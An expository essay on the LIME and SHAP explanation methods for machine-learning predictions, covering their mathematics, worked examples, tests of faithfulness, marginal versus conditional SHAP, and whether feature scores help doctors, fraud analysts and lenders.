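# SHAP and LIME: Faithfulness to the Model and Usefulness to Domain Experts

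## How LIME and SHAP turn a prediction into feature scores

LIME and SHAP explain a trained machine-learning model's prediction for a single case, such as a patient, a card payment or a loan application. Each method gives every input feature a score for how far it pushed the model's output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), from the same university, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings. Both methods became popular. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) counted the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given ten explanation tools, and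 LIME and SHAP had the most.

The mathematics of LIME and SHAP is fairly settled, but whether their scores help anyone is much less so. A score can describe the model correctly and still not help a doctor or a fraud analyst decide what to do.

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc explanation methods, which means they are separate procedures run after training to explain a model's output. Some models don't need one, because a doctor can read a five-line scoring rule or a shallow decision tree and see how it reaches its answer. Nobody can do that with a neural network or a model that adds up the outputs of a thousand trees. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify most explanation techniques as post-hoc and warn that such explanations may not always follow the true rationale of the prediction. LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods of the feature attribution type,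 because they give each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. In their general form they are also model-agnostic, so the user only needs to be able to send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

The people who receive the scores are often experts in medicine, fraud investigation or engineering who usually have no training in machine learning and often have to decide quickly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied fraud review, where an analyst opens a case, sees the model's risk score, a bar chart of feature scores and some short reasons that the software derives from those feature scores, and then enters "risk" or "no risk". In the original LIME paper's medical example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against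 it. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a doctor, who already knows a good deal about flu, can use that knowledge to judge the listed reasons and then accept or reject the prediction. Salih and colleagues are less sure that experts can read the scores so easily. Both methods do a lot of computing that users don't see, and a user who sees a high score for body mass index may not know how it was calculated.

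### LIME

LIME assumes that a model too complex to describe as a whole behaves simply near a single case. Similarly, a curved surface looks flat up close, so it can be described there by its slope.

The procedure begins by translating the case into a row of switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch is a word, present or absent. For an image it is a patch of similar pixels, either left alone or greyed out. LIME then makes perturbed copies of the case by turning off a random selection of switches, and queries the model on every copy. It gives each copy a weight, large if the copy resembles the original and small if it does not. Finally it fits a linear model to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks

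$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $g$ the simple one, $z$ a perturbed copy and $z'$ the same copy written as switches. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with distance from the case $x$, and the term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set that penalty so that the explanation can contain at most $K$ features. A regression method called the lasso, which drives small coefficients to zero, chooses the $K$ features, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.

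The public LIME software works a little differently on tabular data, which is most of the data that clinicians and fraud analysts deal with. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes this version. By default, the software divides the range of each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. It then creates 5,000 perturbed patients by picking a bin at random for each feature separately and drawing a value from within it. The switch for "age" is on if the perturbed patient falls into the same age bin as the real one. Finally, the software fits a ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, but too little to notice with that many samples.

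With LIME's default bins, a coefficient compares a feature lying within a range to it lying elsewhere, for example a patient's age being between 52 and 64 or not. Two patients in all the same bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise. Salih and colleagues instead read a LIME coefficient as the change in the outcome for a one-unit increase in the feature, with the others held constant. That reading is right for an ordinary regression and for LIME without bins, but not for LIME with the default bins.

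The weights define what "local" means. In the default software, a perturbed patient who differs from the real one in $k$ bins has weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, so each changed feature cuts the weight by the same factor. The width $\nu$ is $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ for $d$ features. This makes the neighbourhood wide, because even a perturbed patient who shares no bin with the real one has a weight of $\exp(-2/3)$, or about 0.51, for any number of features. The user can narrow the neighbourhood, but the method has no rule for how far, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that a coefficient can vanish for some widths.

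### SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players to split joint winnings when some contributed more than others. He imagined the players joining one at a time, credited each with the amount the winnings rose when that player joined, and averaged each player's credit over every possible order. SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings.

So SHAP needs to know what the model would output if only some of the features had "arrived". Models mostly cannot run with blanks in the input, and the software therefore fills the gaps with stand-in values from a background distribution, which the user chooses and on which the scores depend. Write $v(S)$ for the output when the features in the set $S$ have their real values and the rest have stand-ins. If $F$ is the set of all features, the score of feature $i$ is

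$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the increase from adding feature $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The property that gives SHAP its middle name is additivity, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

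$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the baseline, the output with no feature present. The feature scores add up to the difference between the baseline and the actual prediction. They must also satisfy two other properties: a feature missing from the case gets a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The second property is called consistency.

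Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found that common importance measures for tree models violate consistency. They used a toy disease model whose score rose only when a patient had both fever and cough. When they changed the model so that cough also added ten points on its own, an existing method that follows the patient's path down the tree gave cough less credit than before.

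Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the stand-in for an absent feature is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. LIME's explanation is also additive, with a baseline plus one term per feature, but its sample weights are chosen by judgement and generally do not produce Shapley values. When they do not, LIME's scores lack local accuracy, consistency or both.

Computing the formula directly is feasible only for small problems, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at thirty. KernelSHAP estimates the scores for any model by sampling feature sets and fitting a weighted regression much like LIME's. Its weights favour very small and very large sets and force the fit to match both the baseline and the actual prediction. TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree models to compute the scores exactly in polynomial time.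 Lundberg and colleagues report that it takes 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

### An example worked by hand

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease from two findings, A and B, and the patient has both. The model outputs 0.1 with neither finding, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, and 0.8 with both.

For SHAP, the baseline is the case where both features are absent, and the features can be added in two orders. Adding A first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, an increase of 0.2. Adding it second raises the output from 0.2 to 0.8, an increase of 0.6. A's score is the average, 0.4. For B, the increases are 0.1 and 0.5, so its score is 0.3. The two scores sum to 0.7, the difference between the output with both features present (0.8) and the baseline output (0.1), as additivity requires.

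For LIME, query the model on all four combinations and let each changed finding halve the weight. The real patient then has weight 1, the patients with one finding 1/2 each, and the patient with neither 1/4. Leaving out the complexity penalty, LIME looks for an intercept $c$ and coefficients $a$ and $b$ that minimise

$$(0.8-c-a-b)^2+\tfrac12(0.3-c-a)^2+\tfrac12(0.2-c-b)^2+\tfrac14(0.1-c)^2$$

The minimum lies at $a\approx0.47$, $b\approx0.37$ and $c\approx-0.08$. LIME thus gives both findings higher scores than SHAP does. For the patient being explained, its linear model outputs 0.76, slightly below the complex model's 0.8. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an early mathematical analysis of LIME, treats this easily computed gap as a hint about how far to rely on the interpretation.

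Changing the weights changes the scores:

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Baseline or intercept | Total for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, baseline "both absent" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| LIME, weight halves per change | 0.47 | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.76 |
| LIME, ever narrower kernel (limit) | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.80 |

This pattern comes from the joint effect of A and B. On its own, A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7, so 0.4 of the risk appears only when both are present. A list with one score per feature has no separate entry for that 0.4, so each method has to include it in the scores for A and B. SHAP splits it evenly, adding 0.2 to each. LIME adds a share of $1/(1+r)$ to each, where $r$ is the factor by which changing one finding multiplies a sample's weight. When $r=1$, the share is half, so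 equal weights reproduce the SHAP scores here. With three or more features they generally would not. As $r$ shrinks towards zero, the amount added to each finding approaches the full 0.4, which counts the joint effect twice. The default width for two features makes $r$ about 0.72, and the scores would be roughly 0.43 for A and 0.33 for B if the four combinations appeared equally often in the sample.

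Every row is arithmetically correct. The 0.60 in the last row is how much the output would fall, from 0.8 to 0.2, if A alone were removed from this patient. SHAP's 0.40 averages that drop with the effect A would have had in a patient without B. Someone who read the SHAP score as that drop would underestimate the change in risk by 0.2, even though the Shapley value is correct. Lundberg and colleagues offer an extension, SHAP interaction values, that reports the joint effect separately, but it produces a table of numbers instead of a list.

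### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports the way a model produces its output, while plausibility is how right the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other, and in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing them is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

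Jacovi and Goldberg name the original SHAP paper among the works that conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and its user study suggests why. Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score to 30 crowd workers that gave 5 points for fever or cough alone, 2 points for both, and none otherwise. The workers then divided the 2 points between the symptoms, and their answers agreed with SHAP, which gives 1 to each, much better than with the rival methods. This is decent evidence that people find Shapley's division fair, but that concerns plausibility, and the model was simple enough to explain in a sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model nobody can read, because if they understood the model that well they would not need an explanation.

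Tests of faithfulness therefore have to use the model itself. One test is to erase the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. Where the explanation is itself a small model, as in LIME, another is to check how closely it reproduces the large model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so it will always fail on some input. The LIME rows in the table show this on a small scale, since a linear model cannot match all four outputs and the choice of weights only determines where its errors fall.

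Usefulness is the improvement that an explanation brings to a person's performance on a named task. For example, the analyst catches more fraud, or catches the same amount in less time. Saying afterwards that the explanation was helpful does not count. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the predictions with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlighting does not reflect how the model works. An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. The scores of 0.4 and 0.3 are exact, but a clinician who already thought that both findings mattered may do what she would have done without the scores.

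*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation for explanations. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with experts doing their real task. For example, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher counts their errors. A good benchmark at this level is how much a human-written explanation would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from the explanation, or saying what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it uses. It is by far the cheapest, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people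 have validated the class of model.

The founding experiments sit on the lower two levels of this scheme. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a functionally-grounded test of faithfulness by training small models whose important features they knew in advance, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. In the best known of their tests with people, 27 graduate students with some machine-learning training looked at a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of them trusted it before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The explanations were useful for spotting a bad model, though the researchers had deliberately made this one bad. Neither founding paper's experiments included doctors.

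Later tests came closer to experts' actual work. The 2026 fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, including professional analysts, and recorded 3,735 case reviews, some of them on real transactions. The researchers logged whether each decision was correct and how long it took, and separately asked the analysts how confident they were and how clear they found the explanation. Only accuracy and time bear on usefulness, because the answers about confidence and clarity show how the analysts perceived the explanation.

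## The case for putting faithfulness to the model first

A doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether to believe a diagnosis is using it as evidence about the model. If the explanation misreports the model, the evidence is false, and a clearer chart or more familiar medical terms will not help her. People who put faithfulness first start from this point, which is hard to dispute wherever someone needs to know why a model behaved as it did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adds the case of a developer who wants to find the irrelevant feature behind a wrong prediction. An unfaithful explanation leads him to fix the wrong thing.

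In lending, faithfulness is a legal requirement. A US lender that turns down a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress wanted the notices partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions will discriminate less. The notices can only do this if the reasons are the real ones. Otherwise, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a lender could give a harmless-sounding reason for a denial that was based on a protected characteristic. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, raise the same concern about software that supports legal decisions, where an unfaithful explanation can make biased reasoning look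 principled.

Experts' knowledge does not fully protect them from misleading explanations, because explanations often persuade by agreeing with what experts already know. Suppose a model has learned to predict pneumonia from the hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray, but the explanation highlights a cloudy patch in the lung. If the explanation had highlighted the logo, the radiologist would have ignored the prediction. Instead, it highlights where she would have looked herself, so she trusts the model more than she would have without an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a design that can cause this problem, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to write its own for each prediction. It gets better at writing what people would write, but nothing guarantees that its text matches what the model did. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations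 with their Social Attribution* (2020), they argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue because convincing explanations serve the interests of whoever supplies them.

### Testing whether an explanation tracks the model

Most tests of faithfulness remove features and measure how the output changes. In a deletion test, the researcher removes features in order from highest score to lowest. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores features in the same order, and the output should recover quickly.

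Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply the same idea to a fixed selection, such as the ten highest-scoring words in a text. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 probability that a court case involves a violation. If the ten words alone still produce 0.85, the probability falls by only 0.05 and the selection does well on sufficiency. If the text without those ten words produces 0.3, the probability falls by 0.6 and the selection does well on comprehensiveness.

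A selection can easily pass one test and fail the other. If a document states the decisive fact twice and the explanation marks only one of the passages, that passage is sufficient, but removing it changes little because the other remains. If the prediction needs two passages together and the explanation marks only one, removing that passage changes the prediction, but it is not sufficient on its own.

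El Kacemi and colleagues used both tests on SHAP scores for a language model that reads judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained the model with and without an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotyped associations, using five random seeds for each version. The penalty changed neither accuracy nor the measured disparities between groups, but SHAP's sufficiency got worse for all five seeds. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP's faithfulness may therefore differ between two models that look equally good on the usual measures, in which case a check on one model may not hold after retraining. But sufficiency could also have worsened because the model spread its reliance over more words. No short selection of words could then reproduce its prediction, even if the SHAP scores described the model perfectly.

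Removing features also produces inputs unlike those in a normal training set, such as a text with ten words missing or a photograph with grey squares. If the output falls, the removed feature may have mattered, or the model may behave erratically on strange inputs. Some researchers retrain the model without the removed features, but then they are testing a different model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead describe a language model trained from the start with random words hidden, so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data. They work for the company that built the model, and only people who control a model's training can use this approach, which rules out a hospital that buys its software. LIME and SHAP have the same problem with strange inputs as the removal tests, since both compute their scores by running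 the model on altered inputs.

### Why the tests disagree

Even with perfectly clean removal, the tests can rank explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model that has four on/off features. With all four on, the model outputs 20. Turning off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change implied by the feature scores and the actual change.

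| Scores given to features 1 to 4 | Two highest | Infidelity, one feature removed at a time (low is good) | Loss when only those two remain (low is good) | Loss when those two are removed (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The one in the top row gives the exact effect of turning off each feature, but it does worst on the other two measures. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three are on, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1.

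The same thing happens to LIME and SHAP with the two-finding patient from the worked example. As LIME's kernel narrows, its scores approach the effects of removing each finding alone, which SHAP's scores do not match. Removing both findings lowers the output by 0.7, which is exactly the sum of SHAP's scores, while the sum of LIME's scores approaches 1.1. Which method is more faithful here depends on which changes to the patient matter.

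Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. They reject two other reasons why tests of faithfulness might disagree. The first is that researchers hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, but all eight tests they analyse judge an explanation by the same standard, the model's outputs on the case and on altered versions of it. The second is that the tests are imperfect measurements of a single quantity, but each test computes its own quantity exactly, and the quantities differ.

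A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but a list of scores can be read in several ways, and each reading changes what it has to be accurate about. One reader may take the list as a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, another may take it as a ranking, and a third may look only at the top few entries. Anyone who tests faithfulness has to choose a reading and should justify that choice by what the explanation is for. For explanations of language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

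This weakens the faithfulness-first view less than it may seem to. An explanation can still be clearly wrong under every reasonable definition of faithfulness, and once someone chooses a definition, there is a definite answer to whether an explanation meets it. But a vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful means little unless the vendor names the test.

### True to the model or true to the data

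For SHAP, the most important of these choices is what to put in place of an absent feature. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, draws replacement values from the whole population, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws them only from cases that match the known features. For a patient who weighs 50 kilograms, marginal SHAP may use a body mass index (BMI) of 45, which would make the patient about a metre tall. Conditional SHAP uses only BMI values found in people of that weight.

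An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much this matters. Suppose a hospital database stores a yes/no finding in two fields that always agree, and half of all patients have the finding. The model reads field 1 and returns it as its output, 1 or 0. It ignores field 2. For a patient with a 1 in both fields, the average output depends on which fields are known:

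| Fields known | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Field 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the row for field 2. Marginal SHAP still draws field 1 from the whole population, so the average stays at 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws field 1 from patients whose field 2 is 1, and all of them also have a 1 in field 1.

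The scores come from adding the fields in both orders. Under marginal SHAP, field 1 raises the average by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and field 2 never changes it, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever field comes first raises the average by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each field gets 0.25. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, as additivity requires.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Marginal SHAP shows which inputs the program responds to. Field 2 scores zero because changing it alone would not change the prediction. Conditional SHAP shows which facts about the patient carry information about the prediction. Field 2 scores the same as field 1 because someone who knew only field 2 could predict the output perfectly.

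Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal version of SHAP properly explains a model. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers typed into the program. The numbers cause the output, however the characteristics affect one another in the patient. To measure the effect of one number, a researcher should therefore set it by hand and leave the others distributed as they normally are. Conditioning on that number also shifts the other inputs, so the feature gets credit for their effects. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, assuming that features were independent. By this argument, SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages, and researchers who tried to improve it by estimating the conditional averages more accurately were making it worse.

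In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee instead argue that the choice depends on the application. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving BMI out of the inputs. Marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because BMI correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model did use. That credit would mislead someone debugging the model, but an auditor might want it. A lender can remove a sensitive characteristic from its model's inputs, yet the model can still depend on it through correlated features. Conditional scores can reveal that dependence, although simpler correlation checks can too.

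They then ran one experiment for each purpose. In the loan experiment, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and reset them one at a time to the population average. Following the marginal ranking reduced the model's predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional ranking. The result supports their point but was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the change produced by resetting that feature to its average.

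The biological experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to put weight on one gene from a correlated group and none on the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 true causes, because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had not used. But marginal SHAP did about as well once they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Estimating the quantities needed for conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. All of these models were linear, so the experiments do not show which approach works better for the complex models that SHAP usually explains.

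Sharing credit can also hide a feature. *Feature Importance* (2023) works out an extreme case for a Shapley measure of overall importance. If an important feature has many exact duplicates, each copy gets such a small share of the credit that none appears to matter.

For a domain expert checking a model, marginal SHAP seems the better default. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that it can show a developer whether a model uses BMI or weight when the two are strongly correlated, which conditional SHAP cannot do. However, marginal SHAP depends on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. In the two-field example, it runs the model on a patient with a 0 in field 1 and a 1 in field 2, and no such patient exists. A program that returned field 2 instead would match the original's output for every real patient, but its marginal scores would be 0 and 0.5. Conditional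 SHAP would give both programs the same scores. The difference matters if the fields could ever hold different values, for example because the hospital stops filling one of them in. Neither version shows what causes what in the patient, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version for people who already know that.

### Reading feature scores as facts about the world

Experts usually care more about the patient or customer than about the model, so they are tempted to read a feature score as a finding about the world. In Chen and colleagues' mortality model, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. Even if the score is perfectly faithful to the model, doctors should not conclude from it that raising a patient's blood pressure would help.

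This misreading is common in published research. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, nearly all of them SHAP. They judged that 42.5 per cent treated the scores as evidence about the data itself, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1 per cent in leading journals. Human coders and a language model classified the papers, which took some judgement because authors rarely say when they move from describing the model to drawing conclusions about the world.

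Wang and colleagues then tested how often such readings would be right. They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from formulas they had written, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the amount of curvature and interaction. For each dataset, they searched several types of model for the most accurate one and explained it with SHAP and LIME. To measure direction, they checked whether a change in a feature moved the explanation the same way as the true outcome. To measure strength, they compared each method's ranking of features with the ranking the same method gives when applied to the true formula.

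On average, both methods did well, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME, but both did much worse on some datasets. In the worst cases, LIME's direction measure fell to about 0.5, which is close to chance. SHAP's rank correlation with the true ordering also fell to about 0.5, which still indicates some agreement but means several features were ranked in the wrong place. A researcher with real data has no true formula to compare with, and so cannot easily tell whether their dataset is one of the bad ones.

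SHAP's direction measure rose by an average of 0.104 when model accuracy rose by five percentage points. But accuracy was not enough, because many different models can predict equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and used SHAP to rank each model's features. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature came first for one model and eleventh for another. The rankings cannot all be right about the world, even if each describes its own model correctly. Correlated features made the problem worse, because a model can use one in place of another with almost no loss of accuracy.

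Averaging the scores over the ten models improved SHAP's directions somewhat, and averaging repeated runs helped LIME, but neither removed the bad cases. Comparing the models was more useful as a warning that a ranking might be wrong. Where equally accurate models gave similar SHAP rankings, those rankings tended to match the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets (0.70 for LIME). Agreement between the models' predictions barely correlated with how well the rankings matched the truth (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). Agreement between explanations was a much weaker guide to the direction of effects, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

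These are simulations, so the errors on real business or medical data could differ in size. Still, the conditions were favourable, with thousands of cases and a careful search for the best model. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses, then testing them with other methods. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find promising features and then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions.

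### Necessary but perhaps not sufficient

Supporters of the faithfulness-first view can accept all of this, because the mistake in these papers is in how readers used the scores. But they must concede that an expert can receive a faithful score and still draw a false conclusion from it, or no useful conclusion at all.

An explanation can help users without being faithful, as the system that highlighted punctuation whenever its prediction was wrong showed. Faithfulness is necessary when people use an explanation as evidence of why the model gave its output, which is most of what clinicians, auditors and developers want LIME and SHAP for. Researchers disagree about whether scores for a complex model can be faithful enough for that purpose. Whether explanations that do better on faithfulness tests are also more useful has to be tested experimentally.

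A loan example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how an exact explanation can be unhelpful to the person who receives it. An applicant has a short credit history and has used most of her credit limit, and together these raise her log-odds of default by 4, though neither would raise them alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

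Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but introduce errors in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. The lender therefore has to decide what the applicant should be able to do with the notice before choosing how to rank the reasons.

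## The case that an explanation must answer the expert's question

According to a second view, everyone who explains anything is in the lender's position, because an explanation answers somebody's question and nobody can judge the answer without knowing the question. People who hold this view still want explanations to be accurate, but they complain that researchers have worked hard on accuracy and much less on finding out what doctors or fraud analysts want to know. The view grew out of an older debate in the philosophy of science about what it takes to explain an event, such as the extinction of a species.

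### Explanations as answers to why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the idea its best-known form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He shows that the meaning of the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on which word the speaker stresses. One person may want to know why Adam ate the apple and not some other fruit, while another may want to know why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the second person but not to the first, since any fruit would have done. Each questioner has a set of alternatives in mind, which van Fraassen calls the contrast class. Speakers rarely spell it out, because the context usually makes it obvious.

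Context also determines what kind of reason the questioner wants. Van Fraassen borrows an example about a death in a car crash. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. All four may be right, but their answers do not simply add up to one bigger answer. The planner takes the brakes as they were and considers what would have happened with lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as they were and considers better brakes. Nobody can hold something fixed and vary it at the same time.

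In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), a reprinted part of the same book, van Fraassen writes a why-question as three items:

$$Q=\langle P_k,\;X,\;R\rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact to be explained. $X$ is the contrast class, which includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact counts as a reason. A direct answer asserts that the topic is true, that the alternatives in $X$ are false, and that some relevant fact $A$ is true. A question can therefore assume something false. For example, it makes no sense to ask why a model rated a patient as high risk and not low risk if it rated her as medium.

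Once the question is clear, van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable $A$ is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. The comparison matters because one answer can make another irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Janet's sex then seems to help explain why the university rejected her. It no longer helps explain her rejection once we learn that she applied to the history department, which admits men and women at about the same rate. Van Fraassen has no formula for combining the three standards, and he is less confident about this part of his theory than about the rest.

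On this account, even complete information is not an explanation. Van Fraassen imagines an all-knowing being with no particular interests, who could answer every why-question but never has a reason to ask one. Similarly, a file listing a model's output for every possible patient would be perfectly faithful to the model, but a doctor would still have to decide what to look up.

### What the reader can do with the answer

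Tim Miller's 2019 review of social-science research on explanation brought these ideas to many computer scientists. Miller found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two causes selected from many. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, recommends building on that work. He also repeats a complaint by Miller and two colleagues that AI researchers often build explanations for themselves rather than for the doctors or parole officers who will use them.

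Páez thinks explanations should aim for understanding, which he connects with the ability to say what would happen if things were different. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming, but he does not really understand it if he has no idea what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Páez also accepts that an explanation can be partly inaccurate and still produce understanding. For example, an underground map distorts distances and the paths of tunnels to make the network readable, though it must show the lines, stations and intersections correctly. How much distortion is acceptable depends on who is reading and how much time they have.

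This standard is only slightly looser than the faithfulness-first view. Páez still wants a simplified model of a black box to be as faithful as possible, with its limits fully disclosed, but he would give up some accuracy if it helped the reader understand more.

*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) turns the idea into a definition for medicine. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for their purpose. The paper argues that calling one system more explainable than another has no clear meaning until someone names the audience and the purpose.

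A Beijing hospital used a model to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness. Eight patients in a test set recovered even though doctors had given them very low scores for signs of consciousness, low enough for a family to withdraw life support legally. The model correctly predicted seven of those recoveries. The researchers who built it said that it was interpretable and would reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of different predictors. A scientist may well want to know which predictors matter overall. But a doctor treating one of these patients would probably want to know why the model predicts recovery when her own examination points the other way, and she cannot get that from a general ranking.

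Sometimes users don't need to know why a model produced its output. Nyrup and Robinson describe a sepsis detection tool whose users had little interest in the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. The users wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Feature scores would have given them little of this beyond the names of some inputs. A revision of the framework, *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), describes explaining as an activity with a goal and a particular setting.

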